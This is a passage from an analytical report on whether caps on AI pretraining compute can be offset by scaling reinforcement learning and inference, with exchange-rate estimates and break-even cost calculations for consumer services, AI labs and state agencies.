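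The two positions are compatible because Epoch AI is describing the first few increases in RL and Ord is mainly concerned with later ones. If each tenfold increase in RL brings about the same gain, the early increases are extremely good value because RL starts from such a low base. Ord says so himself. The invented model from earlier, with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, shows how the price rises:

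| RL compute (FLOP) | RL plus pretraining (FLOP) | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^23 | 9.5 × 10^24 | – |
| 5 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^25 | 1.5 times |
| 5 × 10^25 | 5.9 × 10^25 | 4.2 times |
| 5 × 10^26 | 5.1 × 10^26 | 8.6 times |

By Ord's estimate, each step down the table is worth about as much as tripling inference.

The same figures allow a rough estimate of how far a cap would set this developer back. Suppose it had planned to increase pretraining a hundredfold, to 9 × 10^26 FLOP, but a cap made it use that compute for RL instead. Its RL run would be 1,800 times larger. At Ord's rates, this would match about a 12-fold increase in pretraining, slightly more than half of the planned increase on a logarithmic scale. But if better methods have since doubled the slope, the same RL would match about a 150-fold increase in pretraining, and the cap would not set the developer back at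 all.

The first result is close to Ivanov's finding that open-weight models progressed about 52% as fast at a fixed loss as they did overall, but the two calculations have so little in common that this may be a coincidence. The second result shows how much the estimate depends on a slope that outsiders can't measure well. Both results assume that RL's returns stay on a straight line for another three orders of magnitude, which is doubtful.

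### Where the curve flattens

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how performance changes as RL compute grows. They found that an S-shaped curve fits better than the power laws used for pretraining:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R is the share of held-out problems the model solves after RL compute C, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. If B is 1, a developer who uses ten times C_mid gets 91% of the possible gain, and another tenfold increase raises that only to 99%. Ord also thinks his straight lines are the middle part of a larger S-curve.

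When the researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run on a model with 8 billion parameters, it closely predicted the second half. However, the ceiling applies to one combination of model, method and problems, all of which a developer can change. In one comparison, using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the ceiling.

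A regulator therefore could not measure the ceiling once and assume that RL would stop there. It might also be less able to forecast RL progress than pretraining progress. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained small agents from scratch in two video games and successfully predicted their performance at up to 100 times the compute. But they had to replace the average game score with a chess-style rating, because the score did not improve smoothly enough to extrapolate. In one of the games, the best model size did not rise steadily with compute. They conclude that scaling laws need not exist for every RL environment. Their agents were very different from language models, so these results are a reason for caution more than direct evidence about frontier training.

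### How much training compute goes to RL

RL's share of training compute has grown quickly. OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and xAI made a similar jump between Grok 3 and Grok 4. xAI's July 2025 chart suggested that Grok 4 used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had probably not reached that point but were not far off.

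*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, January 2026) reports that the leading companies were concentrating on scaling up RL, which was producing the major gains. Its best example is that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training. If this is right, it strongly demonstrates how far a company can go without better pretraining, although longer reasoning at inference also contributed. The companies rarely publish their compute figures, so RL's share of the compute used for the strongest models of late 2026 is uncertain.

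Cursor's Composer 1.5, released in February 2026, is a clearer case. *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that Cursor scaled up RL 20-fold on the same pretrained model as before, and that post-training used more compute than the base model's pretraining. The model's coding scores kept rising, especially on hard tasks. Cursor then built its next two versions on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the first as comparable to the best systems on public programming tests.

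Cursor was thus in much the same position as a developer under a cap, and it did well. But its example is less encouraging for such a developer than it first appears. Before RL, Cursor gave Kimi K2.5 further pretraining on a large amount of code, which a strict cap might count. And despite its success with RL on another company's base model, Cursor still wanted a better base. By May 2026 it had started training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute, and it expected a major leap in capability.

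### Whether RL creates abilities

How much a fixed base model limits RL depends partly on whether RL creates new abilities or only brings out those the base already has. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. It measures reliability when k = 1 and the range of problems the model can solve at all when k is large.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models solved more problems when both had one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds. On one mathematics set, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts. To rule out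 lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems and found that the base model had produced at least one sound solution to most of them. They concluded that RL had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but had narrowed the range of problems they could solve. Distillation from a stronger model did add new abilities.

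Later experiments have often found the same. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL raised a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites a count in which only 0–1% of the problems in two mathematics sets were solved by the RL-trained model alone, with up to 1,024 attempts. This is unsurprising because, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, the problems that most require new kinds of reasoning are the ones the model never solves, so they produce no learning signal. The paper argues that a suitable curriculum can overcome this.

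There are exceptions, though. When Cursor trained Composer 2, both the average score and the best score over several attempts kept rising. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes ProRL, an unusually long RL project that expanded what a model could solve on some difficult programming tasks but plateaued on others. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to play chess, which let them calculate the probability of every legal move. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted correct moves that had started below 5% probability, but it also strengthened wrong moves.

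Whether RL expands a model's capabilities or only makes it more efficient may matter less for a cap than the dispute suggests. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts capability as expanded only if the trained model solves a problem that the base model could not solve with unlimited attempts. By that standard, a large practical improvement can count as just a gain in efficiency. Suppose a task has 100 steps, a mistake at any step ruins it, and the base model gets each step right 90% of the time. The model would complete the task about once in 38,000 attempts. If RL raised its success rate to 99% per step, it would complete the task more than a third of the time. RL would have added no new ability in the strict sense, but people could now use the model for a task it had almost always failed.

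If RL mainly brings out abilities the base model already has, progress from RL under a pretraining cap should stop once developers have made all of those abilities reliable. Nobody has shown how close today's models are to that point, and they still have a lot of room to become more reliable on long tasks.

### What a better base model adds

There is stronger evidence that better pretraining makes RL more productive. Shen and colleagues pretrained chess models of different sizes on different amounts of data, then gave them varying amounts of RL. Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of RL, and the rank correlation between loss and score reached 0.99 at the highest level of RL compute. Models pretrained on more data also improved more with each tenfold increase in RL. The researchers found the same pattern in a billion-parameter language model they trained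 on mathematical text.

A cap on pretraining would also reduce what a developer gets from each FLOP of RL. Cursor gave three versions of a 30-billion-parameter model different amounts of further pretraining and then identical RL runs, and the versions with lower loss earned higher rewards. Khatri and colleagues found that a much larger model overtook their 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute.

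A cap set near a developer's current level of pretraining might hold it back little at first, because a developer with a growing budget would want to shift toward RL anyway. In the chess experiments, the best share of compute to spend on RL rose with the total budget, from 5% to 32% for one small model. But the best split still put most of the compute into pretraining, and the best amount of pretraining kept growing with the budget. Under a fixed cap, a developer's pretraining would fall further below that amount each time it bought more chips.

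## How much ability extra inference compute buys

A developer that cannot enlarge its base model can still get better results by using more computation on each task. By most published estimates, making up for a tenfold cut in pretraining takes roughly 10 to 30 times as much inference per task. This substitution works over a wide range when correct answers are easy to recognise, and over a much narrower one otherwise.

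### Ways to spend more on one task

The simplest way to use extra inference compute is to have the model write a longer chain of thought, which gives it room to correct itself. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a Google model to revise its own wrong answers to school competition mathematics problems. The training examples showed it at most four earlier attempts, but its answers kept improving after the fourth revision. It also changed about 38% of its correct answers back into wrong ones, so the researchers had to choose the best answer from the whole series instead of taking the last.

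A developer can also run the model many times on the same problem. If each attempt has an independent probability p of being correct, the chance that at least one of n attempts is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance and 500 give more than 99%. But the developer still has to find a correct answer among the 500. A program can do this if the answers are formal proofs or computer code that comes with tests.

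When no such program exists, the developer can sample many answers to each problem and choose the most common one. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) cite Minerva, a Google model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 33.6% to 50.3% when researchers used this method. The gains stopped before 100 samples. The method works only if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one, and further samples do not change which answer is most common.

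Another option is to train a second model, called a verifier, to score the attempts. The verifier's mistakes then limit the gain from making more attempts. Snell and colleagues found that simply choosing the highest-scoring of many attempts favoured answers that one verifier had wrongly scored highly.

Search uses a verifier to judge unfinished solutions, which is often harder than judging a final answer. After each step, the program drops the weak branches and extends the promising ones, much as a chess program does with moves. Snell and colleagues equalled the results of plain repeated sampling with as little as a quarter of the computation by matching the method to the difficulty of each problem.

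Finally, a developer can give the task to several agents working in parallel. *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference poster by Caparelli Piochi, says a single agent task can involve hundreds of model calls, each with long reasoning. Extra agents help most when the work divides into parts that can proceed at the same time, and less when each step depends on the one before. One agent's unnoticed error can also spoil the others' work.

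### The exchange rate

Suppose a cap cuts a model's pretraining compute by a factor of k. To keep performance the same, inference compute per task must rise by a factor of about k^a. A tenfold cut in pretraining therefore requires ten times as much inference if a is 1, and about 32 times as much if a is 1.5.

The exponent depends on how much the cut in pretraining lowers the model's chance of success on each attempt. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of solving a problem within ten attempts. If the cut lowers its success rate to 1%, it needs about 105 attempts for the same chance. If the cut lowers the rate to zero, more attempts don't help. The exponent therefore varies with the task, the model and how the inference compute is used.

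The exponent also depends on whether one counts inference in tokens or in FLOP, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. If cutting pretraining compute by a factor of k reduces the number of parameters by a factor of k^b, the exponent in FLOP equals the exponent in tokens minus b. For developers who scale parameters and training data together, b is about 0.5, so after a tenfold cut each token takes about a third as much compute. If a developer cuts only the training data, b is zero and the compute per token doesn't change.

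The difference is large. Suppose a developer wanted a model with a trillion parameters, but a cap cut its pretraining compute 100-fold and left it with 100 billion parameters. If a is 1.2 when measured in FLOP, the smaller model would need about 250 times as much computation to match a 10,000-token answer from the larger one. Each of its tokens takes a tenth as much computation, so it would have to generate about 25 million tokens.

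### Early estimates, from 2021 to 2024

In an early study, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 versions of the game-playing program AlphaZero to play Hex, in which two players each try to connect opposite sides of a board. With ten times more training compute, a program could play equally well using about 15 times less compute during play, so the compute needed during play fell in proportion to training compute raised to the power 1.18. This trade-off ended once the program examined only one position before each move.

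Jones had expected a given amount of computation to add much less ability during play than during training. He suggested that the two were close because a program at play has to solve only the current position, while training has to prepare it for every position. His rate already accounts for a smaller network needing less computation per step. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reuses his data, measures computation during play as the number of positions searched multiplied by the FLOP needed for each.

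In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson extended the comparison to language models in Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*. For most language tasks, they expected that 10 to 100 times as much inference compute could make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. For tasks that take several reasoning steps, 100 to 1,000 times as much could make up for a hundredfold cut. These estimates measure compute per inference, so they also account for the lower compute per token. They exclude tasks that mainly need specific facts, which a model cannot work out if it never learned them.

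Snell and colleagues then compared a small model using extra inference with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered each question once. Both had the same total compute, so the small model could use the compute it saved in pretraining for inference. Its token budget per question depended on how many answers the models would give over their lifetimes. In the three cases studied, that budget was between 16 and 258 times the large model's. The small model generally did better on easy and medium questions. On the hardest ones, extra inference helped very little and more pretraining worked better.

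This comparison accounts for the cheaper tokens, but it favors inference in another way because it ignores that, without a cap, a developer could build the larger model and give it extra inference too.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Toby Ord extended the earlier work to reasoning models and proposed, as a rule of thumb, that each tenfold increase in inference is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. He based the rule on Jones and on Villalobos and Atkinson, so it too includes the effect of tokens that take less compute. The rule implies an exponent of about 1.4.

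In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) grouped published results by the models' training compute. The best models trained with around 10^25 FLOP used about 111,000 tokens to score 70% on the GPQA Diamond science questions, while those trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but these figures differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude.

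This measurement does not account for smaller models using less compute per token. If they need a third as much, the exponent falls from 1.16 to about 0.66, and less than five times as much inference compute makes up for a tenfold cut in training compute. The correct adjustment is probably smaller. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b but has only 1.4 times as many active parameters, those used to process each token. The GPQA figures also mix models from different companies and dates, so part of the gap may not be due to training compute.

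| Estimate | Kind of task | Exponent a | Counts cheaper tokens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Hex | 1.18 | yes |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | most language tasks | 1 to 2 | yes |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | step-by-step reasoning | 1 to 1.5 | yes |
| Villalobos and Atkinson | cheaply checked answers | about 1.5 | yes |
| Ord's rule of thumb | general | 1.4 | yes |
| Ruiloba Portilla | science questions | 1.16 | no |
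| Ruiloba Portilla | reasoning over long texts | about 1 | no |

Some recent results are striking but do not establish a general rate at which extra inference compute improves ability. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters, given enough inference compute, beat one with 405 billion on a set of 500 mathematics problems. The best inference method depended heavily on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. Caparelli Piochi points to DeepSeek-R1, which matched o1's reported performance after about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training, roughly a third of the EU threshold. But R1's performance also owed much to RL, so it is better evidence of the combined effect of RL and inference than of inference alone.

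A developer can also prepare a capped model for heavy inference. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted a formula to 106 small models to find the best combination of parameters, training tokens and number of attempts. It found that a model that will make many attempts at each problem should be much smaller than usual and train on far more text. Each attempt is then weaker but uses less compute, so the model can make more attempts within the same inference budget. The analysis accounts for this saving, but assumes that someone can always recognise a correct attempt. None of the models had more than a billion parameters, so the result may not hold at the frontier.

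A compute cap would allow developers to train smaller models on more tokens, because it limits only the product of parameters and training tokens. A loss cap might even encourage this. For a given amount of compute, the smaller model has a worse pretraining loss than a conventionally proportioned one, so it would be further from the limit while solving more problems through repeated attempts.

### Where the trade stops

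An exchange rate between training and inference compute is useful only over the range in which extra inference still helps. Villalobos and Atkinson found that a single technique typically cut the training compute needed by about a factor of 10. They thought combining techniques might cut it by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and did not expect savings beyond a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 on ordinary tasks. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* likewise describes the useful range as often spanning a few orders of magnitude.

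Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off after some number of tokens in every half-year of model releases he examined. That number has generally grown over time. Models trained with more compute also scored higher at every inference budget.

Ord's rule implies that 10,000 times as much inference could make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP perform like one trained with nearly 10^27. He acknowledges that many techniques stop helping long before that. His main evidence that the range over which extra inference helps was growing is o3, which used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini on the puzzle test ARC-AGI without its scores levelling off. However, o3 and o1-mini are different models, and OpenAI had tuned o3 for the test, so the comparison doesn't show that a single model could benefit from extra inference across the whole range.

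Newer models may also have a longer range because they can benefit from more compute than they used in training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, reports that some models now keep improving far beyond the largest amount of compute they used on any training task, even though RL on those tasks is what taught them to use long reasoning. He calls this "compute extrapolation". He thinks companies are still learning how to achieve it, and expects further gains from teams of agents and from better handling of long working records. If he is right, ranges measured on earlier models understate what a capped model could do.

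The price of a given result also falls over time. Epoch AI found that reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. After allowing for the newer model's higher price per token, the cost had fallen about threefold. Epoch AI puts the overall decline at very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At that rate, a 250-fold increase in the cost of an answer would disappear in two and a half to three and a half years. The decline might be slower under a cap, because some of it comes from training better small models.

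### Why charts make the gains look cheap

Companies usually plot scores against inference compute on a logarithmic axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same amount. A straight line on such a chart means that compute must grow exponentially for scores to rise steadily, although the even spacing makes the increases in compute look equal.

In OpenAI's chart for o1, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. If a score of 20% costs $1 per problem and scores rise in a straight line against the chart's logarithmic compute axis, 30% costs $2.15, 70% costs $46 and 80% costs $100. The first ten-point gain costs an extra $1.15 and the last costs an extra $54, although they look the same size on the chart.

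In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord points out that simply running a model repeatedly gives a similar line, so the line's shape is weak evidence that a company has found a better way to reason. He would look for a steeper line or a higher final score, and would compare models at the same cost. OpenAI's ARC-AGI results for o1 and o3 could not be compared that way, because the more expensive version of o3 used over 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest version of o1.

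That version of o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for about $3. The $3,000 figure was probably too low. Ord (2025) noted in April that the estimate for the cheaper version had risen from $20 to $200 per task, and he presumed that the estimate for the expensive one had risen from $3,000 to $30,000. He told the podcast 80,000 Hours that, to solve one puzzle, the model had written as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*.

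High costs matter less when one success is very valuable. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a post on LessWrong, raises the possibility that a $100,000 query could solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not. A mathematician needs to find a proof only once, after which anyone can use it without paying for the search again. The logarithmic axis is more misleading for services that must pay the same high price for every user, because their total cost grows with the number of users.

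### Checkable and open-ended work

Extra inference helps more when solutions are easy to check. The clearest example is AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that wrote solutions to programming problems. Villalobos and Atkinson examined two ways of scoring it. If AlphaCode could submit only ten of its attempts, about 28 times as much inference could make up for about a tenfold cut in training. If it could test every attempt, a millionfold increase in inference could make up for a 10,000-fold cut.

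The exponent is about 1.5 in both cases, so in these results the unlimited check extended the range of the trade but did not improve its rate. The larger figure is uncertain because it comes from extending a fitted curve over twice the range of the data, and because the gains eventually stopped on an easier mathematics test.

Programming and formal mathematics are therefore the abilities that a pretraining cap is least likely to limit. Villalobos and Atkinson also mention chip design and hacking. An attacker can often tell at once whether a break-in attempt has worked, and with a copy of the target software can make many attempts without alerting its owner. A cap might delay a model's general improvement but still leave it able to find software flaws through repeated attempts.

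Some tasks with clear answers still favour more pretraining. A check can identify a correct solution only if the model produces one. For each extra token, the larger gpt-oss model gained about five times as much as the smaller one on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. On tau2-bench, where a model uses tools to help simulated customers, the smaller model gained more. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that larger models generally make better use of extra inference on harder tasks, though the pattern isn't exact.

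Experts may disagree about which of 500 drafts of a business strategy or policy proposal is best, and testing one in practice may take years. More inference can still improve the work by giving the model time to plan, criticise and rewrite. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thinks existing models could probably produce a thought-provoking novel if a program directed many model calls, according to The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*. That is an informed guess, and the published exchange rates do not cover this kind of work. A developer under a cap could generate as many drafts as its compute allowed, but would still need someone with good judgement to choose among them.

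## Deployment volume and who gains from the switch

A developer pays for pretraining once but for inference on every task, so whether extra inference is a cheap substitute for a better base model depends on how many tasks the model will perform. A tenfold rise in inference per task could ruin a company that answers a billion people's questions, but it might add little to the budget of a government agency with a million hard problems.

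### The break-even volume

Let T be the compute used for training, N the deployment volume (the number of tasks the model performs over its working life) and q the inference compute per task. Then:

total compute = T + N × q

Suppose a cap cuts training compute T from 10^27 to 10^26 FLOP, and the developer has to raise compute per task q from 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP to get equally good results. A model with 100 billion parameters uses 10^15 FLOP to generate about 5,000 tokens. The developer saves 9 × 10^26 FLOP on training and uses an extra 9 × 10^15 FLOP on each task, so the break-even volume is 10^11 tasks.

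At 10^6 tasks, the extra inference comes to 9 × 10^21 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the training compute saved. At 10^13 tasks, it is 100 times the training compute saved. A service with a billion users who each ask one question a day would reach break-even, where the two are equal, in 100 days. If each user asked 27 questions a day, the service would reach 10^13 tasks in about a year.

The example assumes that a tenfold cut in training requires ten times as much inference, an exchange-rate exponent of 1. Other exponents within the range of published estimates move the break-even point considerably:

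| Exponent | Inference per task under the cap (FLOP) | Break-even volume (tasks) | Extra inference at 10^13 tasks, relative to training saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 4.6 × 10^15 | 2.5 × 10^11 | 40 times |
| 1 | 10^16 | 10^11 | 100 times |
| 1.4 | 2.5 × 10^16 | 3.7 × 10^10 | 270 times |
| 2 | 10^17 | 9 × 10^9 | 1,100 times |

The break-even number of tasks falls by a factor of nearly 30 from the best case to the worst. This difference matters to a developer expecting around 10^11 tasks, but at 10^6 or 10^13 tasks the conclusion is the same in every row. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a critical review, finds that the evidence does not establish one common exponent, so a regulator would do better to use the whole range.

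A stricter cap also lowers the number of tasks at which the developer breaks even. If the cap cut training compute a hundredfold, to 10^25 FLOP, and inference compute per task rose a hundredfold, the developer would break even at 10^10 tasks.

Not every task needs the extra inference, however. A capped model can probably convert a recipe to metric units as well as an uncapped one. If only 1% of tasks need the tenfold increase, the break-even point rises from 10^11 to 10^13 tasks. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, makes the related point that deployment is often specific to the query. A developer can direct inference at the hard or valuable queries, but must pay for a larger training run before it knows what users will ask.

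### What break-even does and does not show

Below the break-even deployment volume, a smaller training run with more inference uses less compute in total. A developer that cared only about compute could have chosen it without a cap, so the cap does little to set it back. Above break-even, the developer has to use more compute for the same results, but it may still go ahead if each task is worth the cost of that compute.

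An Nvidia H100 chip generating text at a tenth of its peak speed performs about 10^14 FLOP a second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts Anthropic's effective price for an H100-equivalent in 2024 at about $1.95 an hour. At that price, a task costs roughly half a cent before the cap and roughly 5.4 cents after it. Few businesses would drop a task worth a dollar over that difference, even if they had 10^13 such tasks.

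The calculation compares two ways of reaching the same quality, so it leaves out the option of running the larger model with heavy inference. A cap takes that option away even from a developer with very few tasks. The calculation also assumes that extra inference can bring the smaller model up to the larger one's quality.

Compute is also an imperfect measure of cost, because chips work less efficiently when generating text than in pretraining. If pretraining runs at 35% of peak, the training saved in the example is worth about $1.4 billion, and the developer breaks even in dollars at roughly 3 × 10^10 tasks instead of 10^11.

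A company that uses one model for several purposes should add up the tasks from all of them. The number of tasks from its research staff alone might be far below break-even, but if the same model also serves the public, the company's total may be far above it.

### Developers already make the opposite trade

For some years, companies with many users have used extra training to make inference cheaper. The Chinchilla scaling laws, which DeepMind published in 2022, gave the best split between parameters and training tokens for a fixed training budget, usually summarized as about 20 tokens per parameter. They did not include the cost of running the model after training.

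In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) included the cost of inference when they calculated the cheapest combination of parameters and training data for a given quality and demand. They found that a developer expecting around a billion requests would spend least by training a smaller model for longer than Chinchilla recommended. They also trained 47 models, and quality kept improving at up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. But scaling laws fitted only to ordinary ratios of tokens to parameters overestimated how much the additional tokens would help at very high ratios.

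Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, give the trade as a formula with the same structure as the break-even calculation above:

break-even output tokens = extra training cost of the small model ÷ its saving per output token

Suppose a model with 10 billion parameters trained on 12 trillion tokens performs as well as one with 20 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion. By the usual rules of thumb, the small model takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train and the large one 4.8 × 10^23. The small model uses 2 × 10^10 fewer FLOP per token generated, so this offsets its additional training compute after 12 trillion tokens, or 12 billion answers of 1,000 tokens.

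Developers have moved a long way in this direction. GPT-3 had about 1.7 training tokens per parameter, according to Zhao and Ren, while Meta's smallest Llama 3 model had about 1,875. A cap on pretraining compute would hurt high-volume developers in two ways. They would need more inference per task, and they would be less able to make that inference cheap in their usual way, by training a small model on more data.

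*Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) observes that this kind of calculation requires an estimate of how many tokens the model will generate during its lifetime, which the developer can hardly know before training. Roberts and colleagues object that Sardana and colleagues counted only single answers, not repeated attempts. But their own method sets an inference budget for each query, so it doesn't account for total demand.

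Zhao and Ren show how to treat uncertain demand. If costs per token are fixed, the expected saving depends only on average demand, while the chance of saving anything depends on the whole distribution. Suppose the capped developer from the first example has a 90% chance of selling 10^10 tasks and a 10% chance of selling 10^13. Average demand is about 10^12 tasks, ten times break-even, so the cap raises the developer's expected compute considerably, even though there is a 90% chance that it will use less compute than it would without the cap. A start-up with little money might prefer the cap, since it would pay most of its costs only once it had customers.

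### A mass consumer service

Companies rarely report the number of tasks in their accounts, but the break-even rule also works with compute shares. In the first example, an uncapped model at break-even would use 10^26 FLOP for inference over its lifetime, a tenth of its training compute. A developer is therefore above break-even if it would normally use more than a tenth as much compute for inference as for training.

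In 2024, OpenAI spent nearly four times as much on serving its models as on the final training runs for the models it released. It spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing, and Epoch AI estimates that $5 billion of this went to research and development (R&D), which leaves about $1.8 billion for serving. The final training runs took only 9.6% of the R&D spending, or $480 million. The ratio would be somewhat lower in FLOP, because training uses chips more efficiently, but serving would still use well above a tenth of the compute used in those runs.

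The share of compute used for inference then grew. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, after using a higher share for R&D in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The 2025 split probably excludes the computers on which Microsoft ran OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, which could amount to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's fleet.

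Anthropic spent more on training and other R&D in 2025 ($4.1 billion) than on inference ($2.7 billion), according to Epoch AI's estimates from press reports. Its spending has since grown rapidly. Between July and September 2026 alone, the company's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, so the 2025 split may be a poor guide to the present one.

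A mass service could not afford to use ten times as much inference on everything. Doing so in 2025 would have raised Anthropic's inference bill from $2.7 billion to $27 billion, against revenue of $4.5 billion. Stopping all R&D would have saved only $4.1 billion.

For a hypothetical service with a billion users and 10^13 tasks a year, the cost of inference would rise from $54 to $540 per user. Some professionals would pay that, but advertising would be unlikely to cover it for everyone else. Users might also have to wait longer, because a chain of thought ten times as long takes about ten times as long to write, though running several attempts in parallel need not take longer than running one.

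The company would more likely give most users weaker answers than the uncapped model would have and sell heavy inference to those who need it. Better chips and software would gradually relieve the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. At the faster rate, a tenfold increase would take about a year and a half. But new capacity will already be in use before any cap takes effect, since demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

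### A laboratory's own research

AI companies also use their models to develop better ones. These research tasks are fewer than consumer queries but much longer. Suppose one takes 10^18 FLOP without the cap (about five million tokens from a 100-billion-parameter model) and 10^19 FLOP with it. Break-even then falls to 10^8 tasks.

A laboratory with 2,000 researchers would reach that in a year if each gave agents 200 such tasks every working day. At the chip price used above, this would cost about $1,080 per researcher per day without a cap. That much use is plausible. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices it charges customers, and those at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

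A large laboratory may therefore be near or even above break-even on its research alone. It can still afford the switch much more easily than a consumer service can. In the example, annual inference for research would rise from $540 million to $5.4 billion. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so the increase would be about a tenth of its budget, before subtracting its savings on training. A company would probably pay this if it expected better research to determine whether it stayed ahead.

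A developer that used more AI agents internally would be continuing an existing trend. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling roughly every month, a pace that would produce a tenfold increase in less than four months. Much of this work is coding, which is well suited to extra inference. Researchers' attention is a tighter limit, since more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

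The company could take the necessary chips from other uses. There is a small example of this at OpenAI, although it involved RL rather than pretraining. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models to more secure research environments because of preliminary evidence that they might have critical cyber capabilities. In the RL workloads that OpenAI analysed, the compute allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week, but the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. This offset about 85% of the decline, and the total hardly changed.

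Evidence from one week at one company suggests that a rule covering one use of chips will leave very few of them idle. It isn't enough to measure how much research progress was lost, and the other models may have been poor substitutes. A pretraining-only cap would also leave most research computing untouched. Final training runs, which include training after pretraining, made up 12.3% of R&D spending on compute at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese companies. Limiting the rest of that spending would require a wider cap that also covers research compute.

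### A state agency with few but valuable tasks

The cap would matter least, in cost terms, to an organisation that wants a limited number of answers and values each one highly, such as an intelligence agency that uses a model to look for exploitable flaws in a million pieces of software.

If each search takes 10^15 FLOP without a cap and 10^16 with one, the cap raises the cost of the whole project from about $5,400 to $54,000. If the agency instead needs the long agent tasks from the laboratory example, the cost rises from $5.4 million to $54 million. A million such tasks is still only 1% of the break-even volume, and a government might consider even one important flaw worth the full $54 million.

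No public accounts exist for a project of this kind, but a private bill gives some idea of the scale. Steinberger, the creator of the agent program OpenClaw, ran up $1.3 million a month in OpenAI charges for 100 agents, or $13,000 per agent, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. The article puts the optimised cost at $300,000. Even if a cap multiplied the larger bill by ten, it would come to $156 million a year, an ordinary sum for a major state's security services.

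An agency that rents or obtains a developer's model does not have to recover the cost of training either. The cap would limit it mainly on tasks where extra inference helps little, such as political assessments that nobody can rank. On work that can be checked, the agency could use extra inference to nearly match an uncapped model, at a price that is small relative to its budget.

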